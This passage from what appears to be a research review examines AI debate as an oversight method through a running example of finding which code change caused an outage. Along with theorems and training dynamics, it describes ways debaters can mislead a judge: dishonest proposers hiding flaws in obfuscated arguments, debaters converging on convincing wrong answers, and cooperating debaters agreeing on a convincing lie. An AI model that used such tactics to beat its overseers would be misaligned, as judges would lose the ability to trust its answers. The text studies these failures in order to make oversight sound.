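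Elasky and colleagues compared debates with a setting in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its position as a claim to verify instead of repeating it. How much better the critic was at checking answers than at producing them did not predict where the critic helped.

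Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using known answers. The critics learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but they improved only slowly when their reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict.

A critic that only partly succeeds has a limited effect on training. Suppose its objections cut the judge's acceptance of change 90 from 30% to 6%, and of change 301 from 5% to 1%. If the rewards match these rates exactly, dividing by the standard deviation again gives +1 for change 90 and −1 for change 301, the same as without the critic. The critic does help by making it more likely that every vote in a group is a rejection. With eight votes on each of the four responses, this would happen in about a third of the groups, and those groups would not favour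 change 90.

### How should the judge decide?

So far, the judge has reported an honest opinion. AI safety researchers disagreed in an online exchange about whether this is good enough. One objection concerns early training, when both debaters are poor. Suppose debater B catches A in a false statement about when change 90 went live, but the correct date doesn't rule the change out either. This shows the judge that A is unreliable, but it is hardly evidence for change 301, so an honest verdict gives B little credit for a useful discovery. Honest verdicts may also cause a problem late in training. If the first debater is nearly always right, an honest judge will believe it and pay little attention to objections, so the second debater has less reason to look for them.

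Stricter rules create other incentives. If every unanswered statement counts as true, the debater with the last word has an advantage. If the first debater to say something false loses, the safest strategy is to say very little. For example, A could blame change 90 and refuse to explain, while B could trace the failure through five steps and give the judge five chances to find a mistake.

One reply was that the judge should assume a debater could have defended any statement its opponent didn't challenge. If the opponent does challenge a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement alone. A debater who gives reasons then beats one who gives none, and false reasons become risky once opponents learn to challenge them. The researcher who suggested this conceded that the assumption fails early in training. It is also unclear what a judge may conclude when two conflicting answers both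 survive. Changes 90 and 301 could both survive a short debate, and the judge would then be wrong to conclude that either is the cause.

Another suggestion was that the judge should state a probability for each answer, and that each debater's reward should be its own answer's probability minus its opponent's. If the judge gives change 90 a 10% chance and change 301 a 5% chance, the rewards are +0.05 and −0.05. If one debater proposes change 217 and the judge gives it 80%, against 10% for change 90, the rewards are +0.70 and −0.70. Debates between two unconvincing answers would then matter less than under a pick-one verdict, where the winner always gets the full reward. But this only works if training preserves the size of the rewards. Dividing them by the standard deviation within each group would remove much of the difference in size between debates.

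The researchers also considered what to do when both debaters give the same answer. This will happen often in self-play, and early in training it is no sign that the answer is correct. If both blame change 90, they have nothing to disagree about and the verdict teaches neither of them anything. One participant thought that this did no harm, since the model could keep trying other answers in the hope of winning. Others wanted to make the answers differ, and discussed several ways of doing so:

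- **Give ties to the first debater.** The second debater then has to propose something else. Once the first debater is usually right, though, the judge can assume that the second is wrong without listening to the arguments. Hiding the order from the judge would help, unless the debaters can work out who went second and argue about it.
- **Draw again until the answers differ.** If the model blames change 90 in 90% of its attempts and spreads the rest thinly over many changes, two copies agree 81% of the time, and it takes about five draws on average to get a pair that differs. Rare answers, including 217, would appear in about five times as large a share of the debates. Moving on to a new question instead would be cheaper, but the model would then learn nothing about the questions on which its copies agree.
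- **Reward variety.** Training could pay the model a bonus for giving varied answers and phase it out later.
- **Ask the debaters different questions.** Each would defend its own answer and attack the other's, and the judge would decide who argued better. The answers could no longer coincide, but both could still be wrong, and the judge would have to compare arguments about unrelated subjects.

If the debaters must give different answers, they can't both blame change 90, so one of them has to defend another change. Unless that change is 217, both answers are wrong and one debater still wins.

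The remaining suggestion was to ask only questions with fixed options and assign each debater a side, as experimenters have often done. In the outage example, "What broke the service?" would have to become "Did change 90 break the service?", and the debaters would find change 217 only if someone thought to ask about it.

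## What do the theorems on debate promise if nobody finds the answer?

The simplest theoretical case for debate relies on equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the debaters blame changes 90 and 301, and a debater who blamed change 217 would beat either of them. The loser could do better by switching to 217, so the two wrong answers are not an equilibrium, and training that leads to an equilibrium can't stop there. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lies are easier to refute than to tell, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every equilibrium.

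The argument assumes that the debater can find change 217, that it can defend that answer against the best objections, and that the judge will accept the defence. If the debater can't find the change, the first assumption is false. A debater can write "217" as easily as "90", but a strategy is a rule for answering whatever question comes up. "Name the change that caused the outage" is a strategy only for a debater that has some way of working out which change that is.

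### Two wrong answers can be an equilibrium

An ideal judge would always prefer the true cause to any other change, but could still prefer change 90 to every other wrong answer. The debaters have no evidence, so to them each of the 400 changes is equally likely to be the cause. If both blame 90, each wins half the time. With such a judge, a debater that switches to another change wins only if that change is the cause, a 1 in 400 chance. Both should therefore keep blaming 90, even though the judge is ideal and 90 is almost certainly wrong.

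Now suppose a debater can trace the failure back step by step, finds the cause with probability *p*, and can tell whether it has succeeded. It names the cause if it finds it and blames change 90 otherwise. Against an opponent who always blames 90, it wins with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 (ignoring the rare outages that change 90 did cause). This is above one half for any *p* above zero, so searching helps even if it seldom works. With *p* = 0.3, the debater wins 65% of the time. Once both debaters search, neither can do better by changing strategy, but if their searches are independent, both still blame 90 in 49% of debates.

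A debater that can't tell whether its search succeeded has to name whatever the search produced, so it loses to change 90 whenever the search went wrong. Searching would then improve its chances of winning only if *p* were above one half. Even when searching helps, the debaters have to discover this during training, and the equilibrium argument assumes that they do.

### The 2018 theorem assumes that the players find everything

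Irving and colleagues' theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one debater makes a single statement, the answer is yes when there is a statement that the program accepts. If an opponent may reply, there must be a statement that the program accepts whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever". With polynomially many turns, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of yes/no questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game whose rules limit the number of moves.

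The debaters can't both be wrong in this setting, because one argues for yes and the other for no. Both also have unlimited computing power, so they find a winning statement if one exists.

An open-ended question can be turned into yes/no questions, but this doesn't help debaters with ordinary abilities. Nine binary digits are enough to number 400 changes, and the correct answer, 217, is 011011001. Nine debates could each settle one digit, with one debater defending the correct digit each time. Debaters with unlimited computing power would arrive at 217. But if the debaters had no idea what caused the outage, they would have no arguments for any digit, and a judge who tossed a coin each time would get all nine right once in 512 attempts on average.

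Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real debaters to reach all of PSPACE. They also show how a debater could prove that a question is out of reach. Suppose two debaters disagree about who would win a board game, and their debate is limited to 100 moves. One claims that 100 moves are too few to decide the game, then plays to delay the end. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the claim was justified. But this proves only that the debate is too short, and a debater who says that nobody can identify the cause of the outage has no similar way to prove it. Irving and colleagues also point out that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to expose it.

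### Both debaters can know the truth and still give a wrong answer

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study when the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. In their model, both debaters see the complete state of the world, choose their answers at the same time and then take turns presenting evidence. They call a debate "truth-promoting" if every Nash equilibrium leads to a correct answer.

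In the simplest version of the model, the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on certain facts. Each debater may reveal *N* facts and can't lie about them. The judge forms an estimate from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

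For example, suppose the question is whether the number of heads among three hidden coins is odd, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each debater can reveal two facts. Neither debater can reveal all three coins alone, and an opponent can use its turns on irrelevant facts. As long as one coin stays hidden, odd and even are equally likely to the judge, so the judge's estimate is ½. If the true answer is 1, a debater who says 1 is ½ away from the estimate and loses to a debater who says ½. Both debaters therefore answer ½, which is certainly wrong, even though both have seen all three coins.

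The second premise fails in this example. The outage case is similar, because the debater finds change 217 but drops it when the explanation takes more steps than the debate allows. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate may be unreliable if the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order. That warning sign would be absent in the three-coin example, because the estimate is ½ whoever speaks last.

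Debates are more accurate when no single fact matters too much. Kovařík and Carey consider questions where the first fact can change the answer by at most one half, the second by at most one quarter, and so on. In their debates, each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. After *N* arguments from each side, the error is at most 1/2^√*N*, with √*N* rounded down. With 25 arguments each, this bound is about 0.03.

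Kovařík and Carey mention a possible extension to debaters who see only part of the world, but they do not analyse that case, so their results don't cover debates in which neither side finds the correct answer.

### Defending true claims and defeating false ones

Later theorems, which use something closer to proposer-critic debate, give two kinds of guarantee. Completeness means that a proposer with a true claim can win no matter what the critic does. Soundness means that a critic can defeat a false claim no matter what the proposer does. If the proposer blames change 90, only soundness matters, because nobody has made a true claim to defend.

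Soundness alone is easy to get, since a judge who rejects every claim never accepts a false one. Completeness rules out this judge. It also gives the proposer a reason to keep looking for change 217, because naming it would win the debate.

No theorem of this kind supplies the missing answer. With 400 suspected changes, the engineers could find the cause by elimination, since critics who defeated the claims about the other 399 would leave only change 217. But if the answer has to be a mathematical proof, there is no list of candidates to eliminate.

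### The critic may know that there is a flaw but not where it is

In the prime-counting example, the opponent had unlimited computing power, so it could always say which half of the range had a wrong count. A real critic may be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They credit the researcher Beth Barnes with describing it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

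Their example is a 600-digit number (a size chosen here for illustration) that is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and states for each one that it contains no factor. The smaller factor lies in one of the intervals, so one of these statements is false. To identify it, the critic would have to find the factor, and a widely used kind of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If the rules require the critic to pick the false statement, the proposer will nearly always win.

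*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem. The debater arguing for the correct solution can win with little more effort than it takes to solve the task, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, whereas the attraction of debate was that they could go straight to the disputed part. The guarantee also assumes that the honest debater can solve the task.

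### Catching a false claim by sampling

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the critic an easier task. In their example, the proposer claims that a statistical assumption is reasonable, and everyone agrees that this is true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The proposer says that two-thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the assumption is not reasonable, at most half do, so the proposer has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all papers. The critic doesn't need to know which ones. It picks a paper at random from the two-thirds, and the chance that the proposer misreported it is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

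If the proposer says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper can make the claim false, and a random pick has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and the proposer loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit.

To measure sensitivity, Li and colleagues give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the proposer counts 66 of the 99 papers as support, it takes 17 errors to remove the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With more papers and the same two-thirds share, ρ approaches 4. If the proposer counts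 only 50 papers, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. The critic picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims together weigh at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The judge may not be able to tell whether the chosen paper is correct, so the proposer has to break that claim down in the same way. After *d* rounds, a single claim remains that a human can check directly. If the original claim was false, the proposer loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. If the debaters repeat the debate 293 times, the critic will catch a false claim at least once with 99% probability, using 293 human judgements. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take about 970,000. In general, about ρ^*d*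 log *n* repetitions make it very unlikely that a false claim gets through, where *n* is the length of the question. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^*d* under any protocol that gets information about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

This protocol can defeat a wrong answer about the outage even if neither debater has found the right one. Suppose the proposer blames change 90 because 66 of the 99 affected servers reportedly recovered when the engineers undid it, and everyone agrees that recovery of a majority would show that change 90 was the cause. If it wasn't, at least 17 of the 66 reported recoveries are false. A critic who knows nothing about change 217 can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one.

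But the agreed rule has to be right. If everyone had agreed that a recent change to the failing component must be the cause, the proposer could defend change 90 using only true statements, and the critic would have no lie to catch. Li and colleagues assume that correct answers to the sub-claims always lead to the correct conclusion, and that human judges can easily verify this.

The completeness guarantee applies only if the proposer can answer every sub-claim that might come up and knows an argument whose sensitivity stays below the limit in every round. It therefore doesn't apply to a proposer that never found change 217.

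### How far does stability solve the problem?

An argument is stable if its sensitivity is low. The false argument about the 600-digit number has a sensitivity of 1,000, because a factor in any one of the 1,000 intervals would overturn it. It is therefore not stable, and the critic can object without having to find the factor. The proposer could try to keep the sensitivity low by cutting the range in half each round, since an argument with two halves has a sensitivity of only 2. But it would take about a thousand rounds to reach individual numbers, and the debaters agree on the number of rounds in advance.

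The same objection would succeed against the interval argument for a number that is prime, because it concerns only the form of the argument. It therefore also defeats true claims if the proposer has no stable argument for them. Suppose the explanation of how change 217 caused the outage has five steps that must all be true, so its sensitivity is 5. With a limit of 4, a proposer who found the correct answer would lose by giving this explanation. The judge could raise the limit to 5, but 1/ρ^*d* would then fall from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125 for a three-round debate, so it would take about twice as many repetitions to catch a false claim.

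Mathematical proofs have this form too, since one wrong step can invalidate one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean and debate only less exact claims that many pieces of evidence support. They leave open how many important questions have stable arguments.

### What prover-estimator debate adds

The idea of stability comes from prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper. (The first version of their main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of them later found and corrected.) In this protocol, the proposer is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. The estimator states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It earns more for a larger error, but only if it got the direction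 right. For the 1,000 intervals, the estimator can give each statement a 99.9% chance of being true. To profit from this, the prover would have to know which interval contains the factor.

The guarantee is average-case, so it holds on average over a range of questions, and an estimator could do well on typical outages but fail on the one that change 217 caused. Li and colleagues' guarantee is worst-case, so it applies to every question that has a suitable argument.

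The two protocols also differ in what the critic has to know about its opponent. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can use the same sampling procedure against every proposer. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays, so the theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. To approximate this in practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies.

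Prover-estimator debate has one advantage when answers are missing, because the prover's average payoff can reveal the failure. A prover that answers every question correctly and has a stable argument each time can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Against a good enough estimator, a prover that answers only a share *s* of the questions correctly earns at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the fully correct prover can earn at least 1/256, while one that is right 60% of the time would earn at most about 0.6/256. In self-play with pick-one verdicts, by contrast, the average reward is one half whether the answers are right or wrong.

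However, the theorems for both protocols cover only yes/no questions, so the payoff measures accuracy on those. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that in open-ended tasks one debater propose and defend a solution, but they don't prove anything about how it finds one. Suppose the engineers asked the prover whether each of the 400 changes caused the outage. It could answer "no" every time and be right about 399 of them. If it had stable arguments for those answers, it would earn almost the full payoff without identifying the cause.

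## Can training lead to an answer that debaters rarely or never propose?

An equilibrium describes where training might end, but training starts from the answers the model already gives. Suppose the model blames change 217 in one attempt out of a million, and the judge prefers this answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. A simple calculation suggests that 217 would take over fairly quickly if training responded to every possible answer, but real training responds only to answers the model actually gives.

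### If training could see every answer

Let *x* be the share of attempts in which the model gives the correct answer, and let *w* be the chance that the correct answer beats a wrong one. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. In self-play, the correct answer's average reward is 0 when the opponent is also correct, which happens with probability *x*, and *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1 when the opponent is wrong. Its overall average reward is therefore (2*w* − 1)(1 − *x*). The average over all the model's answers is 0, because one copy always loses what the other wins.

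Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology, describes how the shares change if better-paid answers spread. In the form that *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) gives, the logarithm of an answer's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. For the correct answer, this means

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = (2*w* − 1)(1 − *x*)

With *w* = 0.8, the rate is about 0.6 while the answer is rare. The odds *x*/(1 − *x*) grow exponentially at that rate, so an answer that starts at one in a million reaches a share of one half after ln(999,999)/0.6, or about 23 time units. (The length of a time unit depends on the learning rate.)

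| Starting share | Time to reach one half if *w* = 0.8 | If *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.5 | 35 |
| 1 in a million | 23 | 69 |
| 1 in a billion | 34.5 | 104 |
| 0 | never | never |

Rarity matters less than the judge. At *w* = 0.8, an answer that is a thousand times rarer takes only 11.5 units longer. At *w* = 0.5 the answer's share stays constant, and below 0.5 it shrinks. A share of zero stays at zero however good the judge is, because the equation only multiplies the existing share.

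This model is only an illustration, but some training methods resemble it. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) proves that a simple learning rule follows the replicator equation as its steps become very small. *RSPO* (2025) describes a self-play method for language models derived from multiplicative weights, a step-by-step rule related to the equation. According to *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), one advantage of such updates is that they never reduce an answer's probability to zero if the starting model could give that answer. By the same logic, they can't introduce an answer that the starting model could not give.

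The model also assumes that the correct answer does equally well against every wrong one. Suppose instead that 217 beats most wrong answers 90% of the time but beats change 90 only 40% of the time, and that change 90 makes up a fifth of the wrong answers. The average win rate of 217 is still 80%, so its share starts growing at the same rate as before. But if change 90 beats the other wrong answers 95% of the time, its share grows even faster, and 217 is matched more and more often against the one answer it tends to lose to. The share of 217 peaks at about 2.5 in a million after three time units and then declines. After 23 units, when it would have reached one half in the simpler model, it is down to 0.06 in a million.

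### Ordinary gradients are slower with rare answers

The speed also depends on how training adjusts the model. Suppose the model has a numerical score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax formula. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that plain gradient ascent then changes each score at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus the average, multiplied by the answer's current share. Because of this extra factor, if the correct answer starts with a share of one in a million, the only alternative is change 90, and *w* is 0.8, the correct answer needs about 830,000 time units to reach one half instead of 23.

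According to the same paper, natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores, recovers the replicator equation. Neither 23 nor 830,000 is a forecast for a real language model, which has no separate score for each answer. When training makes one answer more likely, it also affects the answers to similar questions.

### Training only sees samples

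Suppose training draws 10,000 attempts before each update. If the model blames change 217 once in a million attempts, the batch has about a 1% chance of containing that answer. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes sampled natural-gradient training as replicator dynamics plus random noise. For a rare answer, the noise can decide the outcome. The average growth over many training runs may match the equation, but it comes from the few runs that draw the answer.

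In the other runs, verdicts between wrong answers still change the probability of 217. Suppose the model blames change 90 in 50% of attempts, 301 in 30% and various other changes in 20%. One verdict multiplies the winner's weight by 1.1 and divides the loser's by 1.1. If 90 beats 301, the weights become 55, 27.3 and 20, which add up to 102.3. Rescaling them to total 100% makes every answer outside the debate, including 217, 2.2% less likely. If 301 beats 90, the weights add up to 98.5, and rescaling makes the other answers 1.6% more likely. *BroRL* (2025) gives the general rule that answers outside the sample tend to lose probability when the rewarded answers in it outweigh the penalised ones.

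If the judge usually prefers the more common wrong answer, rarer answers keep getting rarer as training continues. If 90 rises from 50% to 99% of the model's answers and all others shrink in proportion, an answer that appeared once in 1,000 attempts will appear once in 50,000. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that such a decline can become permanent. In a small simulation with three correct answers, training concentrated on one, and the other two were sampled so rarely that they received almost no further updates and did not recover.

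Larger samples help eventually, but making a small sample somewhat larger can make matters worse. Suppose the judge accepts change 90, which the model blames in 29% of attempts, and change 217, which it blames in 1%, and rejects everything else. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group of *N* attempts produces an update without containing the rare answer:

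(1 − τ)^*N* − (μ − τ)^*N* − (1 − μ)^*N*

τ is the share of the rare answer (0.01) and μ is the share of all accepted answers (0.30). The first term is the chance that 217 doesn't appear in the group. The other two remove groups in which the judge accepts or rejects every answer, which cause no update. The result is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8 and 28% for groups of 128. Groups of 2 often cause no update, which does no harm, and groups of 128 usually contain the rare answer.

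Plyusov and colleagues studied tasks in which every accepted answer is correct. They simulated 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but medium-sized groups concentrated it on a small fraction of the correct answers. This narrowing is tolerable if any correct answer will do. In the outage, however, the popular accepted answer is wrong, so the same narrowing would remove the only correct one.

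Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how correct answers disappeared during training. They studied a method with no judge, where a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer to a mathematics problem. On one test set, for the problems that one small model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer was the most common one in about 58% of the early training steps, but in almost none of the steps in the last third of training. Across three models and two test sets, the models got worse on 21.6% of the problems and went from failing to solving only 0.7%. Debate doesn't have to fail this way, because a judge can reward a correct answer that few attempts give. But if the judge tends to favour familiar answers, popularity will again help an answer win, and correct answers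 may disappear for the same reason.

### How many successes are enough?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare action has to succeed during training before a model learns it. They trained small language models on a puzzle game in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. If the key has failed several times, the lock may have changed, and a hammer becomes the better choice. The researchers wrote all the games the models first learned from, so they could control how often a model tried the hammer before reinforcement learning began.

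When those games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned it. When they showed it in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training cut the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

Before training, the researchers could compute the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win, and this number predicted which runs would succeed. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. A second success in the same group added little, so many small groups worked better than a few large ones with the same total number of attempts. Runs could also learn rare actions with more training. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned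 the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of 35 is specific to their game and training method. If it did apply to an answer that appears once in a million attempts and wins 80% of its debates, training would need about 44 million attempts. The rules also decided who won their game, whereas a debate needs a judge to recognise the correct answer each time it appears.

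Their experiment also produced an important exception to the rule that zero stays zero. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle during training, but its probability of switching tools there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to try the other tool when the usual one fails. Similarly, a model that has learned from many outages to trace failures back step by step could name change 217 even if it had never blamed a change like it. The method of finding such answers has to appear and win during training, but each individual answer does not. This is a good reason to train on questions of varying difficulty, since a debater may find answers to the easier ones with the same method it needs for the hard ones.

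Better exploration could save some of the effort. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish between the number of rewards that training needs and the number of responses that the model has to generate. Common methods wait for a good response to turn up by chance. Methods that deliberately look for informative responses can learn from far fewer rewards, which would help if a person has to judge every debate. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the model by sampling from it has to draw roughly as many responses as the starting model would need to produce a good one by chance. (The exception is when training has to keep the model so close to its starting point that it couldn't make the good response common anyway.) Deliberate exploration could therefore spare the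 judge most of the million debates, but the model would still have to generate a very large number of responses.

### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

So far the debaters have learned only by repeating what won. They could also reason about what kind of argument the judge accepts. Two earlier papers on learning in debate, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), leave out this reasoning. They assume that debaters can consult an oracle, a procedure that immediately returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. With this oracle, the method in *The Hidden Game Problem* takes no longer per round when there are more possible arguments. In the outage example, however, the oracle would have to return "217", which the debaters can't find.

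*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debate without the oracle. In each of *T* rounds, the debaters receive a yes/no question and hold a proposer-critic debate, in which the critic is called the responder. The judge then announces which answer the debate has established. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. For each possible judge and question, the proposer could establish exactly one answer whatever the responder said, and this answer counts as the truth if that judge is the real one. A mistake is a round in which the proposer chose the wrong answer. The debaters see the judge's verdicts but never learn directly which rounds were mistakes.

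The usual goal for each debater is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. This goal is useless for the responder. In the worst case, the proposer always gives the correct answer with irrefutable arguments, so any responder loses all *T* rounds. By this standard, a responder that never objects to anything is as good as any other.

Lechner and colleagues therefore use regret, which doesn't count losses that a debater could not have avoided. The responder's regret excludes losses in rounds where the proposer's case was irrefutable. The proposer's regret equals its losses, since a proposer with knowledge of the judge could win every round. The number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two regrets.

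The bound holds because the proposer makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so the number of mistakes is at most *T* minus the number of those rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, so *T* is the sum of both debaters' losses. Suppose 60 of 100 rounds are irrefutable, and the proposer loses 25 rounds and the responder 75. The proposer's regret is 25 and the responder's is 75 − 60 = 15, so there are at most 25 + 15 = 40 mistakes.

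### An error that nobody challenges

Their first example has four possible judges. In terms of the outage, suppose the question in every round is "Did change 90 cause the failure?", and the proposer can support its answer with either the deployment log or the error log. Only one of the two logs is decisive for the judge. If the proposer cites that log, the judge announces the correct answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer cites the other log, the judge announces whichever answer the responder gives. The debaters don't know whether the correct answer is yes or no, or which log is decisive, so there are four possibilities for the judge.

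The proposer has four combinations of answer and log to try. It picks one at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and discards it after a loss. In the worst case, no other strategy loses fewer rounds on average.

Now suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer, which is as good as any other strategy if only its worst-case losses count. If the proposer starts by saying "yes", which is wrong, and citing the inconclusive log, the responder says "yes" too, and the judge announces "yes". The proposer has won, so it repeats the same wrong answer forever. It starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at least *T*/4. (It can also start with "yes" and the decisive log, lose, and then switch to the inconclusive one, which raises the chance of getting stuck to one third.)

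A responder that always disagrees has no regret, because it wins every round that it could win. Every combination except the correct answer with the decisive log now loses. The proposer discards 1.5 combinations on average before finding the right one, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds follow. The responder doesn't need to know the correct answer, only to object every time. In one of the two cases the proposer may be wrong forever, but its own results would not show which case it is in, because it loses at most 1.5 rounds on average in both.

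Ordinary debate training would probably not get stuck in this way. A responder that always agrees loses every round, but it would win the first time it objected to the wrong answer. A reward for winning would therefore teach it to object, as long as it sometimes tries to. Training can't reward behaviour that doesn't occur, so if the responder never tries, the wrong answer persists. Change 217 never appears for the same reason.

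### Would cooperating debaters learn faster?

Lechner and colleagues also compare debaters who compete with debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. In their example, one question can come up repeatedly, and the judge always announces its correct answer whatever the debaters argue. There are also endless other questions, all with the answer "no", but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will work, and the responder can win if the guess is wrong.

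If every question is new, the proposer can't do better than guess, so it loses half of the rounds on average. Any strategy that loses at most half of the rounds on average is therefore as good as possible in the worst case. That includes a foolish strategy that ignores earlier verdicts on the recurring question and guesses its answer every time. If only that question comes up, this proposer makes *T*/2 mistakes on average, while cooperating debaters would remember the first verdict and make at most one.

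This is weak evidence against making debaters compete. A competing proposer could also remember the first verdict. It would still lose half of the rounds in the worst case, so it would meet the same standard, but it would make at most one mistake. The *T*/2 mistakes arise because the standard is too loose to rule out a bad strategy. Training also can't easily give the cooperating debaters their goal of avoiding mistakes, because nobody tells them which answers were mistakes. A reward based on the judge's verdict could again lead two debaters with a shared interest to agree on a convincing lie.

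### What a few wrong verdicts can do

The results so far assume that the judge never errs. Occasional wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes, even when all debaters cooperate. In one example, every question has the same answer, and three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead the judge to it. The debaters can choose their arguments at random and propose whichever answer the judge has announced most often. On average, they make fewer than 9 mistakes, however long they continue. Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds, something corrupts the verdict and makes it wrong. The judge then announces the correct answer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information. The debaters can only guess, so in 300 rounds, about 100 corrupted verdicts cause an average of 150 mistakes.

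Wrong verdicts can do more damage when the informative arguments are hard to find. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments, and the correct answer is "yes" if one of them convinces the judge and "no" if none does. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to test all 40. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes. But if up to 100 verdicts can be wrong, an argument may fail 100 times and still be the one that works. To rule out all 40, the debaters have to test each one 101 times, which takes 2,020 rounds.

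In general, if cooperating debaters can limit themselves to *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. But when learners see the correct answer after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. Debaters are more vulnerable because they learn from a verdict only what that one debate established, so one wrong verdict can hide the only argument that would have revealed the truth.

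These examples are all artificial, and Lechner and colleagues chose them to show what can go wrong rather than what usually does. The wrong verdicts can also fall exactly where they do the most harm, which is a pessimistic assumption for a judge who makes honest mistakes. The bigger difference from the outage is that only one side proposes an answer and there are only two possible answers, so a proposer who gives up the wrong one automatically switches to the correct one.

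## What happened when debaters were trained on answers they wrote themselves?

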